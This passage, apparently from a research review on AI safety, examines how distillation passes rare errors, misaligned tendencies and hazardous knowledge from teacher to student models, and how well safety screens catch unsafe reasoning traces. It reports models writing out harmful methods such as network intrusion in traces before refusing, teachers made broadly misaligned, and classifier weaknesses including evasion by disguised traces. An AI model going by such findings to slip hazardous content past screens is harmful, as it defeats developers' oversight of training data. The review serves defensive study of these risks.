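| 0.0001% | 0.000025 | 0.400 | 16,000 |

In the sampled version, a student that gives the rare option a probability of 0.07% picks it, and can be rewarded for it, only about once in 1,400 visits. Scoring the whole vocabulary applies the sampled version's average update at every visit, which removes the wait but keeps the factor $s(1-s)$.

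### A planted error

Li and colleagues tested this with an error that students almost never make. The task was to score eight items and list the scores. They fine-tuned teachers to end the list one item early, which the teachers did in 19% to 22% of samples. The students were smaller models from the same four families (Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Llama and Olmo 3), and none made the error more than once in about 800 samples.

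Every student trained on its own text for 42 steps of 128 prompts. Forward KL raised the error rate by an average of 13 to 23 points, depending on the model, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points in every family. The reverse-KL students still learned from their teachers. In Qwen3, reverse KL reduced the gap between student and teacher, mostly on the scores themselves, but changed it by less than 1% at the point where the list could end early. Forward KL closed more than 70% of the gap at that point.

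Li and colleagues cite a similar result from *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, in which a teacher told to reason in Spanish passed the language on to the student under forward KL but not under reverse KL. The student wrote the text in both cases.

An intervention on the gradient gives the best evidence about the cause. The decision to end the list early accounted for 0.6% of positions and received about 0.1% of the reverse-KL gradient, compared with 5% to 14% of the forward-KL gradient. The researchers scaled up the reverse-KL gradient at that decision to match the size of the forward-KL gradient, leaving its direction and all other positions unchanged. The error then appeared in 20% of the Qwen3 student's samples and 24% of the Llama student's. When they only tripled the gradient, the error appeared in 7% of the Qwen3 student's samples.

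This protection is easy to lose by accident, because developers often blend losses, and a loss of 95% reverse KL and 5% forward KL transmitted the error to 9.6% of samples. A developer might also miss the error. When the forward-KL Qwen3 student wrote its most probable answer to each prompt, 99.7% of the lists were valid, and the error showed up only in random samples.

#### Where the protection ends

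Reverse KL mostly delayed the error rather than preventing it. Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs came to make the error about as often as the teacher, while the other five almost never made it. With full-vocabulary scoring, all five Qwen3 runs learned the error. Llama learned it less often, in one of 24 runs on the same task.

The formula implies that no run would have adopted the error within 210 steps, so it doesn't predict these speeds. One likely reason is that a network uses the same weights at every position, so updates at other positions also change the rare decision. The ratios in the table above explain which loss transmits a rare choice first, but not how long the slower one takes.

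A very low starting error rate was enough to end the delay. In Qwen3 students that began with the error in 0.11% of their samples, the rate rose by 11.7 points within 42 steps of reverse KL, while in those that began at 0.05% it rose by about one point. For a Qwen3.5 model, the starting rate needed to end the delay was somewhere between 0.09% and 0.33%.

When a student learns a common decision from its teacher, it can also pick up a rare one. The researchers built a student that often ran past the end of the list but never stopped early. Training with reverse KL corrected the overrun, but the student also learned to stop early in 9% of samples. When the teacher lacked the planted error, training corrected the overrun just as well and the student almost never stopped early.

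### Facts, skills and rare tokens

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested something closer to knowledge than a formatting error such as a list that ends early. They made 25 lookup tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could only memorise the entries. Every question combined two four-digit numbers and required four lookups. The student learned 20 of the tables. The teacher started as a copy of the student and also learned the other five.

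After on-policy distillation with reverse KL, on prompts that used the missing tables, students from four models answered 13% of questions about those tables correctly on average. Control students, whose teacher lacked the tables, scored 0.03%. On chains of seven such questions, the students scored 0.5%. Forward KL made a large difference in the two models that the researchers retrained with it:

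| Student | Reverse KL, student's text | Forward KL, student's text | Forward KL, teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 54% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 33% | 94% | 93% |

For facts, then, the direction of the KL mattered far more than who wrote the text.

The reverse-KL scores understate how much knowledge reached the student, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. If mistakes fall independently on the four digits, a student that gets 11% of answers right gets about 58% of digits right, compared with 10% by guessing. The rate formula suggests that so much passed because a student guessing among ten digits already gives the correct one a probability of about 10%, which is far from rare.

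Real facts passed less well. Tang and Yang fine-tuned a teacher on 809 questions about facts that became public in 2026, after which it answered 85% correctly. A student distilled on-policy on the same questions fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. Names and dates have many more possible values than a digit, so the student would seldom write the right one by chance. But Tang and Yang didn't repeat this test with forward KL, so the loss may not be the only reason for the failure. They also cite an exception by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, who taught a model new facts on-policy. The teacher was a copy of the model with the information in its prompt.

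Skills passed much more easily. The students could carry out a chain of lookups, where each step uses the previous result, but not a branching calculation that reuses earlier results. After reverse-KL distillation from a teacher that could do both, they solved 79% of problems with branching patterns that neither teacher nor students had trained on, compared with 0.7% for control students.

Correct solutions to these problems were also rare before distillation, when the students solved fewer than 1% of them. But a solution consists of choices the student makes all the time, such as which number to copy next. Because $s$ in the formula is the probability of a single choice at a given point, a rare text made of common choices can pass to the student quickly. Li and colleagues saw something similar in a mathematics run with about 57 times their usual training budget. The student adopted most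 of its teacher's characteristic phrases, including those that had never appeared in 1,024 of its earlier samples. Most of these phrases were made of words it already used.

### Misalignment passes quickly

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) got a result in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that at first seems to contradict ErrOPD. They fine-tuned teachers on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, which made the teachers misaligned more broadly. The students started as the original, well-behaved versions of the same models. All distillation used 240 harmless prompts on other subjects. In text and soft-label distillation, the teacher wrote the responses and a language model removed any that were misaligned. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the responses and the teacher scored only the tokens the student had written.

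The table shows the share of test answers that were coherent but misaligned, averaged over many teachers and types of question.

| Model | Teacher | Text | On-policy, reverse KL | Full soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.0% |

On-policy distillation passed on about as much misalignment as full soft labels and clearly more than teacher-generated text. This held in all three models, even though the student trained only on text it wrote itself.

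The same method can make a student safer. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang et al., 2026) used a model as its own teacher. The teacher, whose prompt included a written safety policy, scored the student's replies to harmful requests. With reverse KL, this cut Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of harmful responses on four tests from 31.5% to 7.0%.

#### How both results can hold

Part of the explanation is that misaligned answers weren't rare to begin with. In one experiment, the unmodified Llama model gave them 6.7% of the time, about 60 times the rate at which Qwen3 students made the list error before they adopted it.

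This can't be the whole explanation, because Askin and colleagues also removed misaligned responses from the student's samples before each update. The filter discarded 15% to 20% of the samples but changed the students' final misalignment by at most one percentage point. The teacher's influence must have come through responses that passed the filter.

A general tendency can do this because it affects many ordinary choices, such as whether to add a warning or how confidently to recommend something. The student makes such choices constantly, so reverse KL changes them easily, and together these changes may shift its behaviour elsewhere. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation, comparing such a tendency to the common decision that carried a rare one in their test. It also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a liking for an animal passes on-policy through screened text.

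The shared starting point probably helps too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a theorem by Alex Cloud and colleagues showing that if teacher and student have the same base weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that students which pick up a trait from unrelated data mainly learn to imitate one fixed vector added to the model's activations. In those experiments, the effect occurred only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Askin and colleagues used low-rank training and a shared starting model. The teachers and students in ErrOPD differed in size, so they couldn't share weights.

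But starting the teacher and student from the same model doesn't guarantee that everything transfers. Tang and Yang's teachers and students also began as the same model and used low-rank training, yet most of the missing facts failed to transfer under reverse KL. So the content to be transferred seems to matter at least as much as the student's starting model.

The experiments also differ in their training. Askin and colleagues made up to about 450 updates, compared with 42 in the main ErrOPD test, and chose the best of several learning rates. Nobody seems to have varied these differences one at a time. Planting both a rare list error and a misaligned tendency in the same teacher would separate the effect of what is planted from the effect of the training setup, because both traits would share the same starting weights, learning rate and number of steps.

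### A student that almost never writes hazardous text

Suppose the teacher gives quillane, the secret sealing compound, a probability of 2% after "The workshop seals its jars with". A student trained on filtered data gives it one in a million. By the formulas above, reverse KL's initial upward push on the word is about 2,000 times weaker than forward KL's. With sampled scoring, the student would write the word only about once in every million times it reached that point.

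As with soft labels on screened text, the recipe is harder for the student to learn than the name, because the student would first have to write something like "quillane, made from". Li and colleagues ran into this limit even with forward KL, when they trained a teacher to replace one item's identifier with a fixed ten-token string. The student learned to depart from the real identifiers in 12% of samples but never wrote the teacher's string in 2,400 attempts. A long, specific sequence may therefore be hard to transfer on-policy with either loss, at least in short runs.

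The slow transfer of rare tokens protects unfamiliar names much better than it protects the quantities in a recipe. A filtered student might give the right temperature a probability of 5% or 10% simply because few temperatures are plausible. If a prompt leads the student to write about the procedure, reverse KL could correct such details fairly quickly, as it did with many digits in Tang and Yang's tables.

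Filtering may leave a larger gap for skills than for facts. The filtered student still knows much ordinary chemistry and biology. On-policy distillation could make it better at planning experiments or finding faults, and a person who supplied the missing facts could then use that ability.

Thinking Machines generally uses on-policy distillation after a stage of ordinary training on text, and that earlier stage can teach the student to write tokens it would otherwise never produce. If a screen misses some hazardous text there, the student may already produce a little of it when on-policy training begins. In ErrOPD, 25 faulty lists in the fine-tuning data were enough to create the 0.11% starting rate from which training with reverse KL spread the error. A screen with high recall can still miss that many, since the example screen with 95% recall missed 50.

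A later on-policy stage with a clean teacher may not undo such a leak. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B partly on internal company documents, then distilled it on-policy from the original Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained on them. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41% during distillation. However, the distillation prompts were unrelated to the documents, so the teacher had few chances to penalise the student's knowledge of them.

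These conclusions are inferred from substitute experiments, because no published experiment appears to have run on-policy distillation on a student pretrained without hazardous material, or even without a harmless stand-in for it. Tang and Yang's students had never been taught the tables, and the ErrOPD students could already finish a list. The most important unknown is how rarely a filtered student would generate the hazardous tokens. A developer could measure this before distilling by running the student over some of the withheld documents and recording the probability it gives each correct token.

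### What a screen on the student's samples can catch

With sampled reverse KL, discarding a hazardous sample before the update also removes the direct reward for its hazardous words. This works only with sampled scoring. If the teacher scores the whole vocabulary, or the loss is forward KL, a response that ends with "wax" can pass the screen and still push the student toward "quillane" after the same harmless prefix.

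Screening the student's text can also keep the teacher from correcting a wrong answer about a hazardous procedure. The student may respond to a prompt on such a procedure with a confident answer that is mostly wrong, and the teacher's scores would then show which parts to change. A classifier that detects topics should flag a wrong answer about as easily as a right one, so the developer can discard it before the teacher scores it. Screening the prompt would prevent the student from writing the answer at all.

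Even when the screen removes nothing important, it gives the developer a running count of flagged samples. In the three long ErrOPD runs with sampled reverse KL that adopted the error, the error's share of recent training samples reached 10% between steps 76 and 118. The evaluations, run every 42 steps, first showed that level at step 126 or later. But the count is a poor guide while a hazard is still rare. If 0.1% of responses are hazardous, a batch of 128 contains one about every eight steps, while a screen with a 1% false-positive rate flags at least one harmless response in most batches.

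Askin and colleagues' filter judged whole responses and removed the openly misaligned ones, but the teacher's tendency still passed to the student through the rest. This kind of screening would have just as much trouble detecting a growing skill, because a student can get better at planning experiments by working only on harmless ones.

Screening the samples can also remove useful safety training. A teacher that reliably refuses can make a student safer by scoring its replies to harmful requests, as in PolicyAlign, but not if the screen discards those replies. The developer could instead have a different teacher score the replies, one that refuses and was trained only on filtered data. That teacher could still teach the student to refuse, and it would have much less hazardous knowledge to pass on.

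## What do reasoning traces carry that final answers do not?

A reasoning model may work through a hazardous method in its reasoning trace and then refuse to give that method in its final answer. Ordinary reasoning distillation trains the student on both the trace and the answer, so such a refusal can pass on much more than a refusal without a trace.

*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) uses a typical text distillation setup. A teacher answers exam questions, the researchers keep the responses with correct final answers, and the student trains on every token after the question. Those tokens include the reasoning trace, which is usually the longest part of the response. On GPQA questions, the more verbose teacher's traces averaged 18,734 characters. If the answer is 500 characters long, screening only the answer would cover less than 3% of the text the student trains on.

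### Unsafe traces behind safe answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, gave harmful requests to DeepSeek-R1 and to R1-70b, a student model made by distilling R1 into Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o judged the reasoning traces and the final answers separately, using the same instructions. The table shows the share of each that it judged safe.

| Test | R1's answers | R1's traces | Student's answers | Student's traces |
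|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 51.6% | 48.5% | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 4.8% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 49.6% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 35.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 33.2% | 18.9% | 28.7% | 15.3% |

These figures give a minimum for the unsafe traces that a perfect answer-only screen would miss. On the jailbreak prompts, 33.2% of R1's answers were safe but only 18.9% of its traces were, so at least 43% of the safe answers came after an unsafe trace. For the student, the minimum is 47%. On the first test, the minimums are 6% for R1 and 12% for the student.

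Zhou and colleagues found two main patterns in these cases. In the more serious one, the model wrote out harmful methods and refused only at the end. In one trace, it went through several ways to break into the United Nations' networks before declining to help in its answer. In the other pattern, the model noticed the risk early and looked for a safer way to respond, mentioning some general information along the way.

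All the prompts were harmful, so unsafe traces would be much rarer in a training set built from ordinary questions. The judge also checked for help with many kinds of harmful requests, but not whether the technical details were right. The results show that answers are a poor guide to traces, but they don't measure how much hazardous knowledge the traces contain.

### Traces that leak after unlearning

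A study by Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, comes closer to hazardous knowledge because it uses the WMDP questions. The researchers took two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and applied RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on hazardous text toward a random vector. OpenAI's o3-mini then sorted each trace into one of four categories:

- C1: irrelevant content or unrelated reasoning
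- C2: additional knowledge relevant to the question or answer
- C3: correct elimination of at least one wrong option
- C4: direct or indirect support for the right answer, or analysis of it

The researchers counted C2, C3 and C4 as leaks. They also developed a method, R²MU, that applies the same treatment to traces the model writes about the hazardous text, while keeping its activations on mathematical reasoning close to the original.

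| Model | Traces that leak | Correct answers | Average on three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% |
| 8B, RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% |
| 8B, R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% |
| 14B, original | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% |
| 14B, RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% |
| 14B, R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% |

After RMU, both models' answer accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, but a fifth to a third of their traces still counted as leaks. This matters to a developer who hopes to make a teacher safe by unlearning before distilling it. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, distillation did not pass the suppressed Korean to the student, but if a reasoning teacher's traces still express the suppressed knowledge, the student trains on it directly.

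However, the study had no control model that had never learned the material. A model that knows nothing about a question but argues for one of four options will pick the right one a quarter of the time, and the judge could count that as C4. Some of the 19.7% and 31.2% may therefore be lucky guesses.

R²MU's near-zero figures on WMDP also need care, because the method may have achieved them partly by making traces unreadable. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) applied R²MU to models trained on facts about fictional authors. On 95% to 100% of the prompts about authors it was supposed to forget, the 8-billion-parameter model produced incoherent text, often without finishing its trace. Garbled traces would probably count as C1, but Maccoby and Wang didn't test R²MU on WMDP, so this explanation is a guess.

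*CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) aims to keep the traces readable. The original model generates a false answer and plausible reasoning that leads to it, and further training teaches the model to prefer these to its own responses. This may suit a model that talks to users, but a teacher trained this way would give its student invented facts.

### How screens perform on traces

Developers built most existing safety classifiers for questions and answers. In *ReasoningShield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial models. Three experts had labelled each item, and about half the items were unsafe. The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.

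Every classifier had a lower F1 score on traces than on answers for every model whose results the paper gives. The drop averaged 16 percentage points and ranged from 0.2 to 35.2. LlamaGuard-1 had the largest drop, on traces from Grok-3, where its F1 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, which means it missed nearly all the unsafe traces. The classifiers weren't good at judging answers either, with F1 scores between 21% and 67%.

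Unsafe traces are hard to detect partly because an unsafe passage can be in the middle of thousands of harmless tokens. But the traces from Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a median length of only 182 tokens, and even among the shortest, the classifiers caught 4% to 36% of the unsafe ones. Many presented harmful information as medical or workplace-safety education.

The researchers then trained their own classifiers, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on 7,000 labelled traces from four open models. The classifiers write an analysis of each trace's steps before giving a verdict. The table compares the larger classifier with other screens on new traces.

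| Screen | F1, open models' traces | F1, commercial models' traces |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | 56.2% | 33.7% |
| WildGuard | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o, standard safety prompt | 76.0% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o, ReasoningShield prompt | 87.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ReasoningShield prompt | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| ReasoningShield-3B | 91.8% | 81.4% |

The 91.8% score was measured on traces from the same four models that supplied the training data. The score was about ten points lower on commercial models' traces, where a general-purpose model given the same instructions did slightly better. A developer may therefore need to retrain the screen for each new teacher or pay for a larger model to screen the traces.

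ReasoningShield-3B correctly labelled 98.9% of the traces that gave actionable harmful details, 81.7% of those that gave only partial or conceptual information, and 89.6% of the safe ones. The safe traces came mostly from safety benchmarks, so false alarms should be rarer on everyday subjects. Recall was 92.9% in the category that includes weapons, drugs, and biological and chemical harms. None of these tests measured recall on the kind of technical detail that WMDP covers.

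#### Judging each sentence

In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled individual sentences in 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces from ReasoningShield's training data. Each of the 56,931 sentences got one of 16 roles, such as overriding a refusal, giving harmful technical knowledge or acknowledging a risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels with the full trace in view, guided by 691 human-labelled sentences. It classed 69% of the sentences as harmful, and 39% of all sentences as giving technical knowledge.

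The best ready-made detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.56 on macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the 16 labels. A 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the data reached 0.64. A hazard screen would have an easier task, because it doesn't need to tell one way of excusing a harmful answer from another. When the researchers merged the labels into harmful and safe, the scores of simple classifiers that read the trace-writing model's activations rose from about 0.5 to above 0.85.

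A more serious problem is that the detectors read each sentence without its context. "This activity is illegal" may lead to a refusal or be a token warning before the instructions. The two cases have different labels, but the detectors couldn't tell them apart. A screen also can't rely on earlier sentences to signal harmful content. In about 70% of the traces that reached such content, none of the five sentences before it expressed caution or made excuses for complying.

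### One trace, screened four ways

Suppose someone asks how to seal jars that stand outdoors, and the teacher knows the secret recipe for quillane. It writes this trace:

1. Wax would soften in the sun, so these jars need something harder.
2. Quillane would hold, and the workshop makes it from resin and ground shell.
3. The mixture needs two hours over a low fire.
4. But that recipe is secret, so I can't suggest it.
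5. Cork under a clay collar would also keep the rain out.

The answer is "Use cork under a clay collar."

| What the screen judges | Likely verdict | What the student trains on after removal |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Harmless | Everything, including the recipe |
| The whole trace at once | Hazardous, unless the safe ending misleads the screen | Nothing, or everything |
| Each sentence alone | Flags 2, misses 3 | The heating time, without the ingredients |
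| Each sentence with the preceding ones | Flags 2 and 3 | Sentences 1, 4 and 5, and the answer |

The trace leaks the recipe even though the teacher rejects it in sentence 4. The loss on each token depends only on the text up to that point, so training pushes the student toward the recipe as strongly as if the teacher had recommended quillane. The student may also learn to reject the recipe, but anyone who can read its traces will see the recipe before the rejection.

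Judging a trace in smaller pieces helps even classifiers that weren't designed to work that way. When Li, Wang and colleagues split 200 traces into 100-token windows and flagged a trace if any window looked harmful, LlamaGuard-4's F1 rose from 50.7% to 76.7% and WildGuard's from 63.9% to 85.3%. ReasoningShield-3B scored 92.5% when given the whole trace in one pass.

But even a low error rate per sentence can discard many harmless traces if one flagged sentence is enough to drop the whole trace. The HarmThoughts traces average 56 sentences. If a screen wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, it will discard 43% of harmless traces of that length. If the developer cuts only the flagged sentences, the same error rate removes just 1% of the text. A screen that checks sentences but drops whole traces therefore needs a much lower error rate, or a stronger model to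 recheck the traces it flags.

### Drop, cut, rewrite or summarise?

Once a screen finds hazardous content, the developer has to decide how much to remove. The studies that measured how much reasoning ability is lost when traces are altered changed every trace in the training set, for purposes other than removing hazards. A hazard screen would alter only a few traces, so the losses below are closer to a worst case.

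| Change to the traces | Test | Score | Score with intact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of steps deleted | Mathematics | 62.3 | 66.3 |
| Two thirds of steps deleted | Mathematics | 53.5 | 66.3 |
| All steps deleted, worked solution kept | Mathematics | 49.5 | 66.3 |
| Cut to 500 characters per block | Web tasks | 31.0 | 41.5 |
| Removed entirely | Web tasks | 33.6 | 41.5 |
| Shortened by another model | Mixed exams | 83.4 | 86.6 |
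| Removed entirely, best run | Mixed exams | 78.1 | 86.2 |

**Dropping the whole trace** leaves no gaps in the reasoning, and it usually does little harm to training because students need few examples. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 traces and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 16.7% to 56.7%. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites work in which about 1,000 good traces produced a large improvement. The same paper found that students learn the most from difficult questions that need longer reasoning. However, long traces are the ones a sentence-level screen is most likely to discard by mistake.

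**Cutting sentences** keeps more data but can break the argument. The mathematics rows in the table come from Li, Cao and colleagues, who deleted reasoning steps at random from 4,618 traces. The model scored 56.7 before any training, so deleting a third of the steps removed about 40% of the gain, and deleting two thirds brought the score below where it started. Lighter cuts may do less harm. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) deleted 10% of steps and concluded that DeepSeek-R1's traces contain more redundant steps than those of gpt-oss-120b. How a trace is cut also matters. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the source of the web results, truncated traces were worse than no traces, perhaps because the student learned to stop partway through its reasoning.

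In the quillane example, cutting sentences 2 and 3 leaves "that recipe" referring to nothing. The developer could instead keep those sentences in the training text, so the rest still makes sense, but exclude them from the loss, as Rathi and Radford did with medical tokens. Nobody appears to have tested this on reasoning traces. Any soft labels would need separate treatment, since the one at the end of sentence 1 may still point to "Quillane".

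**Rewriting** traces to shorten them avoids leaving gaps in the reasoning. In the exam results, Griot and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B shorten the traces to about 14% of their length, which lowered a 9-billion-parameter student's score by 3.2 points. Some other students lost more, up to 8.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Concise Reasoning, Big Gains* (2025), in which DeepSeek-R1 shortened long traces, reports accuracy that matches or beats methods using much more text.

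These rewriters were told to shorten the reasoning, not to remove hazards. Griot and colleagues' prompt asked for the essential steps and key insights, which in a hazardous trace could be the recipe. A rewriter with hazardous knowledge might even correct mistakes in the trace, so a model trained on filtered data would be a safer choice. Rewriting can also make a hazard harder to detect. When Li, Wang and colleagues disguised 100 harmful traces with synonyms, changes of style and similar changes, ReasoningShield-3B caught 87% of the disguised versions and LlamaGuard-4 caught 33%. The developer should therefore screen both the original and the rewritten trace.

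Replacing only the dangerous details in a trace may not make it safe. When Li, Cao and colleagues randomly changed half the digits in their mathematics traces, the student's average score fell by only 2.1 points, which suggests that the student learns how to organise an argument largely from the trace's structure. That structure may be part of the hazard if the trace shows how to plan an experiment or diagnose a failed one. False details aren't reliably protective either, as O'Brien and colleagues showed with falsified biology papers.

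**Training on summaries** leaves much less text to screen. In a small study, *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025), students trained on summarised traces did about as well as those trained on detailed ones. In a larger comparison, Griot and colleagues found that full traces always worked better, so the loss in performance probably depends on the task. A summary of the quillane trace might include only that wax would soften and that cork under clay would keep out the rain. It would leave out the rejected option, along with its example of how to abandon a bad idea, which Li, Cao and colleagues consider important for learning to reason.

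Another option, proposed by Maccoby and Wang, is to stop the leak while the teacher is writing. Their detector reads each sentence together with the question and up to two preceding sentences. At the first leak, the software cuts the trace, inserts a learned vector that steers the model away from the forbidden facts, and lets the model continue. On 400 questions about the fictional authors, one retry removed every leak the detector had found, and total response time rose by 5.9%. But the continuation was a refusal, so a student would learn little about reasoning from it. The detector had also trained on the specific facts it was meant to catch, and the researchers warn that leaks spread over several sentences may be harder to locate.

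## Can harmless samples add up to hazardous knowledge?

A hazard screen checks samples one at a time, but a student learns from all of them together. A screen that classified every sample correctly could therefore still let through hazardous knowledge that emerges from the combination. Experiments show this can happen, most directly when harmless text from a capable teacher improves a student's general skill in a field. Screening the dataset as a whole can limit the problem, but it usually sacrifices some legitimate science.

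Let $h(D)$ be the hazardous knowledge that a student gains from training on a dataset $D$. The most that a perfect screen can guarantee is

$$h(\{d\}) \approx 0 \quad \text{for every sample } d \text{ in } D$$

and $h(D)$ can still be large. The table shows three ways this could happen, using quillane, the invented sealing compound.

| Mechanism | What the harmless samples contain | What the student could gain |
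|---|---|---|
| Scattered pieces | One text lists what the workshop buys for its best jars, and another gives the heating time for their seals | The recipe |
| General skill | Many texts about ordinary waxes and glues | The ability to work out a recipe like quillane's |
| Inference | Records of how the seals behave in heat, frost and water | A good guess at the ingredients, which no text states |

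### Scattered pieces

A student that has learned both pieces of the recipe still has to put them together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with facts about fictional characters. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on separate statements of who a character had married and where that spouse was born, then asked for the birthplace of the character's spouse. The models practised on 450 such pairs of facts and were tested on 243 others. They did well when they could reason step by step, but no better than chance when they had to answer at once, although they could recall each fact separately. They could answer at once if both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or if one came from pretraining.

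Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced a similar failure in small networks trained from scratch on symbols. The lower layers correctly identified the linking item, the equivalent of the spouse in the example above. But the upper layers had mostly learned to output finished answers, not to look up a new fact about that item. The networks could combine two facts only if the second fact had already been used as a second step in training.

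Newer models are better at combining facts from their pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models answer questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" without writing any reasoning.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

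The two newer models got these scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added to the prompt as filler, which helped them considerably. With four steps, every model scored at or near chance. Greenblatt had no official way to turn off Gemini's reasoning, so that model's scores may be somewhat too high.

These limits offer a developer little protection, because if the student has learned all the pieces, someone can probably put them together. A student distilled on reasoning traces can write out the intermediate steps, and a user can ask for each piece separately and then combine them.

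### General skill

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless outputs closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model in a harmful capability. Training on harmful data closed more of the gap.

This is one of the few results that concern real hazardous knowledge. The open model was ordinary, so the harmless text may partly have drawn out knowledge the model already had. A student pretrained on filtered data would have less of this knowledge, so it might gain less. But it could still improve at the parts of the task that depend on general scientific skill, since Tang and Yang's students picked up skills much more easily than facts.

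General skill is the hardest of the three mechanisms to screen for, because the samples contain no hidden hazardous content. A developer who distils a teacher model on science wants the student to get better at science, and much of that improvement carries over to the dangerous parts of a field.

### Inference from indirect evidence

In the best-known test of inference, *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model could work out a fact that a developer had censored from its training data. They gave five large cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city, each giving the labelled city's distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No example named the hidden city, and the researchers added noise to the distances. When asked which city a label stood for, without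 being allowed to reason in writing, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average.

Three distances are usually enough to identify the hidden city, because each one places it on a circle around a known city, and the three circles tend to meet at a single point. A screen for statements that City 50337 is Paris would remove nothing, because no sample contains one.

In another task, the models learned arithmetic rules from pairs of inputs and outputs. They could often write down the rule, even an unusual one such as adding 883, but they did poorly when the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed rules. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both, and developers have released far stronger models since.

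Much of the later work concerns dispositions instead of facts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained to make risky choices then described themselves as risky. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat shifted GPT-4.1's views on subjects such as criminal justice by training it on politically slanted economics answers that passed moderation. On facts, Evans's reading list *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) singles out Greenblatt's results as a notable update to earlier work. Those results show that newer models are better at combining facts they have already learned, but the experiments didn't test whether the models can infer a fact that a filter has removed.

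A hazardous method should be much harder to infer than a city. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to match the label to it, whereas a student pretrained on filtered data may have learned nothing about the method. The harmless text would also have to narrow down each of the method's many details. A student could more plausibly infer a single missing detail, such as a temperature, if it had already learned the rest.

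### Screening the whole dataset

The most obvious approach is to have a language model review many samples together, but Treutlein and colleagues' results suggest that this could miss a lot. When they put up to 200 of the city examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them, the model essentially failed to identify the cities. A stronger reviewer that could reason in writing would probably do better, but it would still have to notice a pattern spread over thousands of samples on ordinary subjects.

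#### Topic quotas

A developer could instead cap the share of the dataset that covers a sensitive topic. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, give some reason to think this could work. They mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models of several sizes from scratch. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the text, but 80% of their facts when the share was 40%. Training for longer barely helped at a 20% share, where the model still knew almost nothing after seeing each biography about 200 times.

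Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and spends it where it reduces the prediction loss most. A fact that appears too rarely isn't worth storing. The minimum frequency $f$ falls as the model's size $M$ grows:

$$f_{\text{min}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\,1+\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how quickly the loss on web text falls with size. The measured exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. A quota that protects a small student may therefore do nothing for a large one.

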